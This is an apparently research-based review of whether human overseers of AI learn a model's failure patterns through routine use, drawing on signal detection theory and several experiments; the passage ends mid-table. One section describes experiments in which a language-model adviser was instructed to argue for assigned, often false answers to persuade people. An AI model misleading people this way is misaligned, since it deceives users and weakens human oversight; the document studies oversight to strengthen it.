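# Do human overseers learn to judge an AI model by using it?

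## What an overseer would have to learn, and how to measure it

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces before or soon after it takes effect. The person might be a radiologist reading a scan that software has marked up, or a programmer approving a coding agent's proposed changes. An overseer is anyone whose job includes accepting, correcting or stopping such output.

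Both organisations and European law rely on human overseers. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed AI systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do, and to stay aware of their own tendency to trust them too much.

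It is less clear whether overseers gain that understanding just by using a model. Anyone who works with a model for a year will have watched it fail many times, so a manager might reasonably pick the people who have used it longest. But if use alone does not teach a model's failures, those people may catch no more errors than a new overseer would, and the organisation may never notice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as something that "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations have to assign people to and train them for. Their framework is based on expert discussion and does not test whether experience could replace training.

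### Knowing the task, knowing AI, knowing the model

The manager hopes for model-specific expertise, meaning knowledge of how a particular model behaves, especially where it goes wrong, that helps a person judge its outputs better. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes the ideal version as a function that sorts every possible input into those the model will handle correctly and those it will not. Real overseers have only a rough, partial version of that function, based on the cases they have seen.

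Domain expertise is skill in the task itself, such as reading scans or writing software, and doesn't depend on knowing the model. A good radiologist can reject a false mark on a scan the first time she uses the software, because she can read the scan. An overseer who catches more errors after a year may therefore just have become a better radiologist. Conversely, a person may rightly expect a language model to fail on a problem and still be unable to solve it, as Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. The joint answer is then wrong, and the score doesn't reflect what the person knows about the model. For that reason, the researchers separately measured how well people predict whether the model will succeed on a given item.

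General familiarity with AI, meaning an understanding of how such systems work, is a separate kind of knowledge, and it may even hinder oversight. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people wrote a cover letter under time pressure with an AI writing assistant. Half saw a video on how to use the assistant, and the others saw one that also explained how it works. The researchers had inserted spelling and grammar mistakes into some of its suggestions. People who saw the fuller explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more errors. The study was small, and a pilot with eight people pointed the opposite way, so it doesn't establish that explanations do harm. Still, understanding the system better did not ensure that people caught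 its mistakes, even ones that any fluent writer could fix.

There are also two ways an overseer might learn about a model. Routine use is working with the model as part of a job or daily life, with no exercise designed to teach its failures. Deliberate training is practice designed to teach those failures, with chosen examples and known answers. Trainers often insert known mistakes, called planted errors, into an overseer's work to test or train detection. An overseer with five years of routine use may have had no deliberate training.

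### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A measure of whether an overseer has learned must separate better judgement from a change in how readily the overseer rejects outputs. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick a faint signal out of noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a right output is a false alarm.

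Suppose that every output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. Two quantities then describe the overseer. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups lie in the overseer's eyes, in other words how well he or she separates wrong outputs from right ones. The acceptance threshold is how much doubt the overseer needs before rejecting. If suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, the standard measures are

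$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all. A higher c means that it takes more doubt to trigger a rejection.

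Take an overseer who reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and who reviews a similar batch a year later.

| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 40 | 20 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| All rejections | 135 | 39 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.1 | 1.8 |
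| Threshold, c | 0.2 | 1.2 |

For the first batch, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12. For the later batch, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives 1.80.

Nearly every figure a manager is likely to see has improved. The overseer makes more correct decisions and overrides the model far less often, and more of the overrides are justified (51%, up from 30%). But these improvements are not good evidence of learning, because the overseer now catches half as many errors as before and lets 30 wrong outputs through instead of 10. Overall accuracy hides this because most outputs are right, and someone who accepted all 1,000 without looking would score 95.0%.

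Most of the change is in the threshold. If discrimination had stayed at 2.12 and only the threshold had moved, the overseer would have caught about 23 of the 50 errors, so the threshold shift alone accounts for about 17 of the 20 additional misses. The fall in d′ may be due to chance, because with only 50 wrong outputs in each batch, a difference of 0.3 is roughly one standard error. The change in c is more than six standard errors.

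Discrimination is hard to measure when errors are scarce. An overseer who meets five wrong outputs and rejects all five has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ has no finite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of people who work with AI, recommends the usual correction, which is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors (here 5.5 out of 6), do the same for false alarms, and estimate d′ over several test items. Even so, a workplace that sees only a handful of known errors a month can learn little about any overseer's discrimination.

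None of this makes a higher threshold wrong in itself. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the rule: reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless rejection}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

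and each cost includes the benefit that the correct decision would have brought. In the example the first factor is 950/50, or 19. If both mistakes cost the same, the overseer should therefore reject only on strong evidence. Over the year the overseer traded 20 extra missed errors for 76 fewer needless rejections, which is a good bargain if a missed error costs less than 3.8 times as much as a needless rejection. It may well be one for product descriptions, and it is hard to imagine that it is one for tumours. The relative skill of person and model matters too. According to the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. An overseer who comes to accept more may thus have learned something true about the model's average quality without getting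 any better at finding its errors.

A high threshold is also different from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag a problem, despite other available evidence. An overseer who misses an error because nothing on the screen pointed to it has not ignored any evidence.

Experiments confirm that discrimination and the decision threshold can change separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy or d′, but they lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before declaring the theme present. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on where they set the threshold. The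 participants were lay people looking for a theme, not for AI errors, so the result applies to oversight only by analogy. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that domain expertise keeps the threshold from shifting.

The threshold can also drift towards suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as overseers that had to approve or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked. The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the account was. But as it grew more detailed, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A measure that counted only the errors caught would have missed this change.

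### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experience makes professionals' judgement trustworthy. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition is impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had seen enough sick infants to recognise the signs of a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how they did it.

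People can develop this sort of recognition only if the environment has cues that reliably predict what happens next, and if they can learn those cues through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nursing and firefighting come fairly close to meeting both conditions, but picking individual stocks lacks reliable cues, and no amount of experience makes up for that. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, there has been a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

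Some environments are worse than uninformative because their feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein call these environments "wicked", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted.

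Skill can also vary within a single job. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting fraud. An overseer could likewise be very good at judging a model's everyday output and have no skill with its rare failures. The overseer might not notice the difference, since Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. Experience can raise confidence without improving calibration, which is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Kahneman and Klein also warn that human operators tend to become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

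*Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, 2008) reports that in many professions, performance does not improve with years on the job. Doctors' accuracy in diagnosing heart sounds is one example. Ericsson's explanation is that people improve until they are good enough and then perform automatically. For most recreational activities, that takes less than 50 hours, after which further repetition adds little. A tennis player does not improve a weak backhand volley by playing more matches, because the shot comes up too seldom and too unpredictably. A coach can improve it by feeding the player one volley after another, starting with easy ones. Overseers face much the same problem with a model's rare errors, which also come up seldom and unpredictably in ordinary use. Ericsson calls the coach's method deliberate practice, and it requires a well-defined goal, the motivation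 to improve, feedback, and plenty of chances to repeat the task and refine it.

Ericsson's larger claims have drawn heavy criticism. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* re-examines his best-known study of violinists. It finds that the data contradict his claim that people who have practised less can never catch up, and that his definition of deliberate practice has varied. That dispute is mainly about what separates the best performers from good ones. The case for training overseers depends only on the more modest claim that people learn little from repetition without a goal or feedback.

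### Three questions to ask of each case

These conditions suggest three questions to ask about any job in which a person checks a model. Do the model's errors follow a pattern? Does the overseer find out about them? Does the model stay the same? If any answer is no, there is little reason to expect the overseer to develop model-specific expertise through routine use. If all three answers are yes, such expertise is possible but not guaranteed, since the overseer may still check the model's work without paying attention.

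One can measure whether a model's errors follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each tests, then looked for skills on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, they found five, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are old now, and sorting the problems another way might have revealed other patterns. But judging from this comparison, an overseer may have fewer patterns to learn in a better model's errors. Stringham and colleagues note that errors scattered over many small categories are likely to be too numerous to remember.

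Overseers need outcome feedback to find out about errors. This is information that arrives after a decision and shows whether the model's output was right. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that people cannot learn whether their verdicts were correct without it, and experiments on repeated use suggest that people need it to adjust. Many workplaces provide this feedback unevenly. In the example above, the overseer accepted 961 outputs in the later batch, 30 of them wrong. Unless somebody traces those 30, they look just like the other 931. A needless rejection is easier to discover, because a colleague who redoes the work will see that the model was right. An overseer who hears mostly about needless rejections will learn to reject less, and that alone could produce the drift in the table.

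Kahneman and Klein's regular environment requires a stable link between cue and outcome, and a software update to the model can break that link overnight. Bansal and colleagues observe that users form their view of a system's competence over many interactions, and argue that developers should keep updates compatible with that view. A new version may make fewer errors overall and still fail on inputs where users had learned to trust the system. A system can also degrade over time without an update, and Gaube and colleagues list this model drift among the risks that overseers are there to catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask how often overseers should be retested, and whether each update or change of staff should trigger a new test.

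## Experiments on repeated use, with and without feedback

In an experiment, researchers can choose where a model goes wrong and see whether people work it out. They can also choose whether to tell people which outputs were wrong, and that choice matters a great deal.

### Learning with an answer after every decision

This line of research began with *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), in which workers hired online inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI named Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that gave the correct verdict but earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Defects followed a random rule,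 so workers could not get better at inspection itself. The only way to earn money was to learn Marvin's error boundary, the dividing line between the objects it judged correctly and those it got wrong.

Workers saw the result of every decision, and on average their earnings got steadily closer to the maximum. In one example, the AI, called Marvin, failed on small circles. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to overrule it on those too. She made another mistake on a small red circle before she began to distrust Marvin on all small circles. It took her at least five wrong decisions to learn this two-feature rule, and most of her mistakes came before round 45. Workers scored higher when one such rule covered all of Marvin's failures than when there were two, and scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features.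 Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which may also have removed some who tried but failed to learn.

Many models report how confident they are, and that confidence can mislead. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. They found out immediately whether it was, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The AI was right half the time, and the two colours had equal numbers of dots, so its confidence score was the only useful clue.

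Each participant used one of four versions of the AI, assigned at random. The standard version was usually right when it reported confidence above 50%. The overconfident version reported higher numbers throughout, so the best strategy was to believe an answer only when the reported confidence was above about 75%. For the underconfident version, the best cut-off was about 25%. The fourth version reversed the signal, so its confident answers were usually wrong. In any version, someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

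| Version of the AI | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard version. They also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a shift in their acceptance threshold alone would not achieve. With the standard version, the share of wrong answers that participants rejected rose from 52% at first to 82% by the end, while the share of right answers they rejected fell from 28% to 10%. Calculated from those group averages, d′ rose from 0.6 to 2.2.

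The reversed version was much harder. Early on, d′ was about −0.4 because people believed the confident answers, and it rose only to 1.0. In that group, 44% of participants never got reliably above chance (the researchers' cut-off was 60% correct over the last 20 trials), compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence *c*, a person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right follows

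$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is the weight they give to the AI's confidence. Once the person learns the truth (*g* = 1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong), both numbers shift in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The α's are learning rates, which vary between people and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. On average, people started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they judged an AI that was 80% confident to be about 83% likely to be right. If it then proved wrong, both *b* and *w* fell. In the reversed condition, people who learned the pattern ended with an average *w* of −2.15, meaning that they trusted the AI less the more confident it was. Those who did not learn it ended with an average of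 0.01. They had stopped relying on the confidence score but had not worked out that high confidence made the AI more likely to be wrong.

In this model, nothing changes without *g*, because a person who never finds out whether the AI was right has no surprise to learn from. Li and Steyvers gave everyone feedback, so their experiment could not test this.

The study does show that ordinary people can gain model-specific expertise quickly when conditions are very good. The pattern was stable and involved a single number that was always on the screen. Because the AI was wrong half the time, each participant saw about 25 known errors in roughly nine minutes.

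### Withholding the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested what happens without feedback, all with the same basic design. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things.

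The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

The experiments differed in who took part, whether they got feedback and how the researchers chose the fifth question. In the first, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second was the same, but its 128 students got no feedback. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Its fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the adviser was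 always wrong. In the fourth, US adults recruited online all got feedback, and some had another participant as their adviser instead of a model. Participants in this experiment were about 90% sure of their answer to the fifth question, and half of those answers were wrong.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
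|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, participant sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, participant sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: feedback, participant sure | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people followed advisers with good records much more often than advisers with bad ones. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, even when an adviser had given four wrong answers in a row. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment favored the worse adviser, but it is small enough to be chance.

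The third experiment also included advisers that did not converse and only displayed an answer, as a classifier displays a label. People followed these advisers' hints less often, but they again needed feedback to learn which advisers were reliable. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an adviser that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

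The adviser was wrong in every one of those fifth conversations, so the 67% is the share of participants who gave up a right answer that they had been almost certain of. Among people whose adviser had the same perfect record but who had received no feedback, the share was only 38%. Feedback had correctly taught the first group that this adviser was usually right, which made them easier to mislead, but it had not taught them what the adviser's errors looked like. In signal detection terms, they now needed more doubt before they would reject the adviser's answer.

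People were poor at telling good advice from bad in the fifth conversation. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 76% of participants when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that may be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded 78% with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.4. Human advisers were less persuasive overall, and participants were better at telling their good advice from bad. They persuaded 65% with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8.

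People distinguished true advice from false better when they were more confident in their own answers. Across the experiments, people who were 50% confident were about as likely to accept false advice as true advice, while those who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept true advice. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability initially answered more questions correctly but did not resist the adviser any better. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

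The early conversations were about questions that participants felt sure of. In the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong, so they resisted many of its errors. Yet by the fifth conversation, they trusted the adviser just as much whether its four earlier answers had been right or wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If overseers behave the same way, they could regularly correct a model's mistakes and still expect its next output to be correct.

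People's opinions of the adviser also did not match how they acted. Participants in the second experiment estimated afterwards that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the others, although they had followed all three equally. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, though 61% of them had just taken its advice. (Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were unsure about these questions.) An overseer who can describe a model's weaknesses may therefore still accept its bad outputs. Participants also could not tell whether an adviser was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

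Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, participants sided with the AI in 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any record, and with human advisers in 50%. This left little room for trust in the AI to rise, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust as they see evidence of errors. However, one exploratory comparison found a gain, from 74% to 90%, for AI advisers with a perfect record.

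These experiments were very different from an overseer's job. Five conversations, which averaged little more than a minute each in the first experiment, cannot show what happens over months, and participants earned nothing for being right. The advisers were trying to persuade people of assigned answers, whereas most errors in ordinary use are accidental. The participants were also lay people, who got only about half of the deliberately hard questions right on their own, and a professional is better equipped to spot an error. However, without feedback, people did not adjust even to an adviser that was wrong every time, which should be far easier to detect than a model that is wrong once in a hundred outputs.

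### Physicians and a model that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked a group of 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also did not match the audio, as a further sign of a malfunction. The trial's description does not include any feedback to the physicians on whether their answers were right.

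The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians must have accepted 42% of the recommendations. When asked an open question afterwards, only six of the 48 said the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen said it had changed when the researchers asked them directly. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

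The sounds themselves gave the physicians evidence against the AI. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. But in the last block, their accuracy after seeing the recommendations was 52%, compared with 65% among physicians who saw the recommendation first. Having people commit to an answer first is often proposed as a way to keep them from relying on an AI, but it did not help here.

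The physicians' confidence in those first answers also fell during the trial, even though the answers got no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves instead of the system. Using a model without learning the correct answers could plausibly mislead people in this way. A disagreement shows only that the person or the model has made a mistake, and a person who already trusts the model strongly will tend to assume the mistake was their own.

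Professional experience made no difference to the results, though only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the mismatched picture from that of the wrong recommendations. The physicians had no patient to examine. Even so, they saw 20 wrong recommendations in 40 recordings, a far higher rate than any hospital would tolerate, and most did not notice the decline.

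A larger study of lay people is consistent with this result but is only weak evidence for it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated how far they trusted 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, without ever seeing the true diagnoses. The researchers found no evidence that the ratings came closer to the AI's actual performance with experience. But their statistical models of calibration over time did not fit reliably, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

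### Averages that hide people who did not learn

Feedback does not guarantee learning either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for ten trials each of grammar questions, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

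To judge how far those reports ought to move, the researchers used a standard rule for learning from successes and failures. Suppose that a person starts out believing that the AI is right with probability *p*₀, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on *S* earlier observations. After *c* correct outputs and *f* failures, the estimate should be

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Under the rule, someone who starts at 80% with an *S* of 10 should drop to about 73% after one failure. On average, people's reports moved about half as far as they should have (slope 0.494). The obvious interpretation is that everyone learns from feedback, but cautiously.

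In the individual reports, however, the reported belief did not change at all after 67.3% of trials. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to what the rule prescribes. An average of about one half can therefore come from a mixture of full adjustments and none. If five overseers in a team of ten learn everything they can from feedback and five learn nothing, the team's average will look like slow, steady progress, and a manager might expect all ten to learn everything eventually.

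Some people never changed their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy during the 30 trials. Their feedback conflicted with their beliefs as much as other people's feedback did with theirs, and both groups started about 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy. By the end of a task, the gap had fallen to 21 points for people who changed their estimates and remained about 30 points for those who didn't. Neither AI literacy nor enjoying effortful thinking predicted who would keep the same estimate throughout a task. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was more surprising.

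Biswas and colleagues warn that people's beliefs may change even when their reports do not, since they may round to a familiar number or not bother to move a slider for a small change of mind. Selecting only the reports that changed also inevitably makes those people look responsive. Still, averages can hide differences between people well beyond this dataset. In Li and Steyvers's reversed condition, the average of 69% correct combined people who had worked out the pattern with the 44% of participants who had not. Finding out whether a particular overseer has learned therefore requires testing that person.

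### The arithmetic of scarce feedback

Participants in the successful learning experiments found out about every error. Overseers in most jobs find out about few of them, and it is possible to estimate how few. The number of known errors an overseer meets is

$$\text{known errors} = \text{outputs per week} \times \text{share wrong} \times \text{share whose truth comes out} \times \text{weeks}$$

Suppose an overseer reviews 200 outputs a week from a model that is wrong 1% of the time, so the model makes about two errors a week. If the organisation establishes the truth for a random 10% of outputs, the overseer will learn of about one error every five weeks, or ten a year. An organisation that replaces the model every three months would give the overseer two or three known errors from each model.

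| Outputs a week | Share wrong | Share whose truth comes out | Known errors in a year | Known errors in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 10% | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 1% | 100% | 104 | 26 |
| 200 | 5% | 10% | 52 | 13 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

At the rate in the first row, an overseer would need almost two and a half years to encounter 25 known errors, the number Li and Steyvers's participants encountered in nine minutes. The last row shows that when a model improves enough to make a fifth as many errors, its overseer gets a fifth as many chances to learn what they look like.

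The errors that come to light also have to share a pattern. In Stringham and colleagues' mathematics test, the one weak skill accounted for about a ninth of GPT-4o's errors. If a workplace model's errors were spread the same way, the overseer in the first row would see about one known example of the model's main weakness each year. The worker in Marvin's factory needed at least five mistakes to learn about small circles, even with only a handful of features to consider.

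This overseer would also struggle to notice a model getting worse. Known errors arrive at random, so even if the model didn't change, the overseer would see none in about one three-month period in 14, and five or more in about one in eight. If the model's error rate doubled, the overseer would see about five known errors in three months, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. In a normal three-month period, the overseer would also learn that about 257 outputs had been right. They might naturally respond by accepting more outputs, which can leave a person more exposed to the next error, as the fifth conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest.

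The estimate is rough. Errors that cause visible harm are more likely to be discovered than random checking would suggest, and a skilled overseer will recognise some errors without being told. The count also need not restart at zero with each new model, because what the overseer has learned still applies if the replacement fails on the same inputs. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* recommends that developers preserve this kind of continuity, but they may not do so. Jones and colleagues had to switch models for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

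An organisation can change some of these numbers by checking whether more of the outputs were correct, as services that give radiologists regular performance feedback do, or by planting errors and revealing them afterwards. One planted error a week would add 13 known errors in three months, five times as many as the overseer would learn of from ordinary work. But planted errors would teach the overseer about the model only if they resembled its real errors.

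## Frequent chatbot users: recognising style, getting results, judging correctness

The experiments above gave people only a short time with an unfamiliar system. People who use a chatbot every day have had far longer to learn how it behaves, and one study suggests that some of them have learned a great deal without being taught.

### Telling AI prose from human prose

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these articles, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The readers worked in batches of 60, giving a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of explanation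 for every article, and were not told which verdicts were right.

Four of the first five readers did little better than chance. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1 with AI articles as the signal. The fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background. On the first batch, these five experts flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. Over all five batches, their majority vote was wrong on one article in 300. The four weaker readers were nearly as confident as the experts, at 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

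The experts mentioned vocabulary, such as the overuse of "crucial" and "testament", in 53% of their explanations. They also mentioned predictable sentence patterns, grammar that was too perfect, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One expert paid attention to names. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude. The weak readers wrongly treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, when people make more.

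The experts received no training or feedback in the study, as Russell and colleagues emphasise, but their ordinary work had probably given them something just as good. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows what wrote it, so every draft is a labelled example of AI prose. The same phrases recur across these drafts, and an editor also sees plenty of human prose to compare them with. These conditions are close to those under which Kahneman and Klein expect intuition to become skilled.

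It is much less clear how often this happens. To find the four additional experts, the researchers tested ten people who edited AI-generated text, used language models frequently and had worked as writers or editors. Five failed a screening test of five difficult articles, and one more failed the full first batch of 60. The screening test was so short that someone guessing would pass it 19% of the time, so it may also have excluded some good readers. Still, most of the ten did not qualify on this test, despite having the right background. The later batches are a fairer test of the experts' accuracy, because the first batch was also the entrance exam and candidates needed 54 out of 60 to pass.

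There is also no record of how well the experts could do this before they began using AI. They were mostly editors, proofreaders and writers, so some of their skill may come from working with prose. But that can't explain all of it, because three of the four weak readers also wrote or edited for a living. The fourth used chatbots daily, but not for writing. With nine people, the study can show that the skill exists but not what produces it.

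Other studies have mostly failed to find it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that accuracy in telling AI text from human text is often near chance, even among peer reviewers judging abstracts from their own field. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) directly tested whether people who use language models more often are better at recognising their writing, and found no significant relationship, with or without feedback. However, it asked only how often people used these models, so it would have grouped the daily user who did poorly in Russell and colleagues' study with the experts.

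Practice at the detection task itself may not help much either. *TURING* (2026) reports a negligible learning effect of 0.1–0.2%. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people, who could not tell machine-written fragments from human ones. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements, then declined after about 30, apparently from fatigue. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left very few human ones for comparison. These results don't contradict Russell and colleagues, because an average over many ordinary readers can hide a few excellent ones. They do suggest that frequent use rarely produces the skill by itself.

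### When the model changes

Each batch tested the experts on a different kind of AI text. In the table, the first number is the percentage of AI articles the expert caught, and the second is the percentage of human articles the expert wrongly flagged. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, then told the model to avoid those clues.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding known clues | Articles misjudged, of 300 |
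|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 | 15 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 | 36 |
| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 64 |
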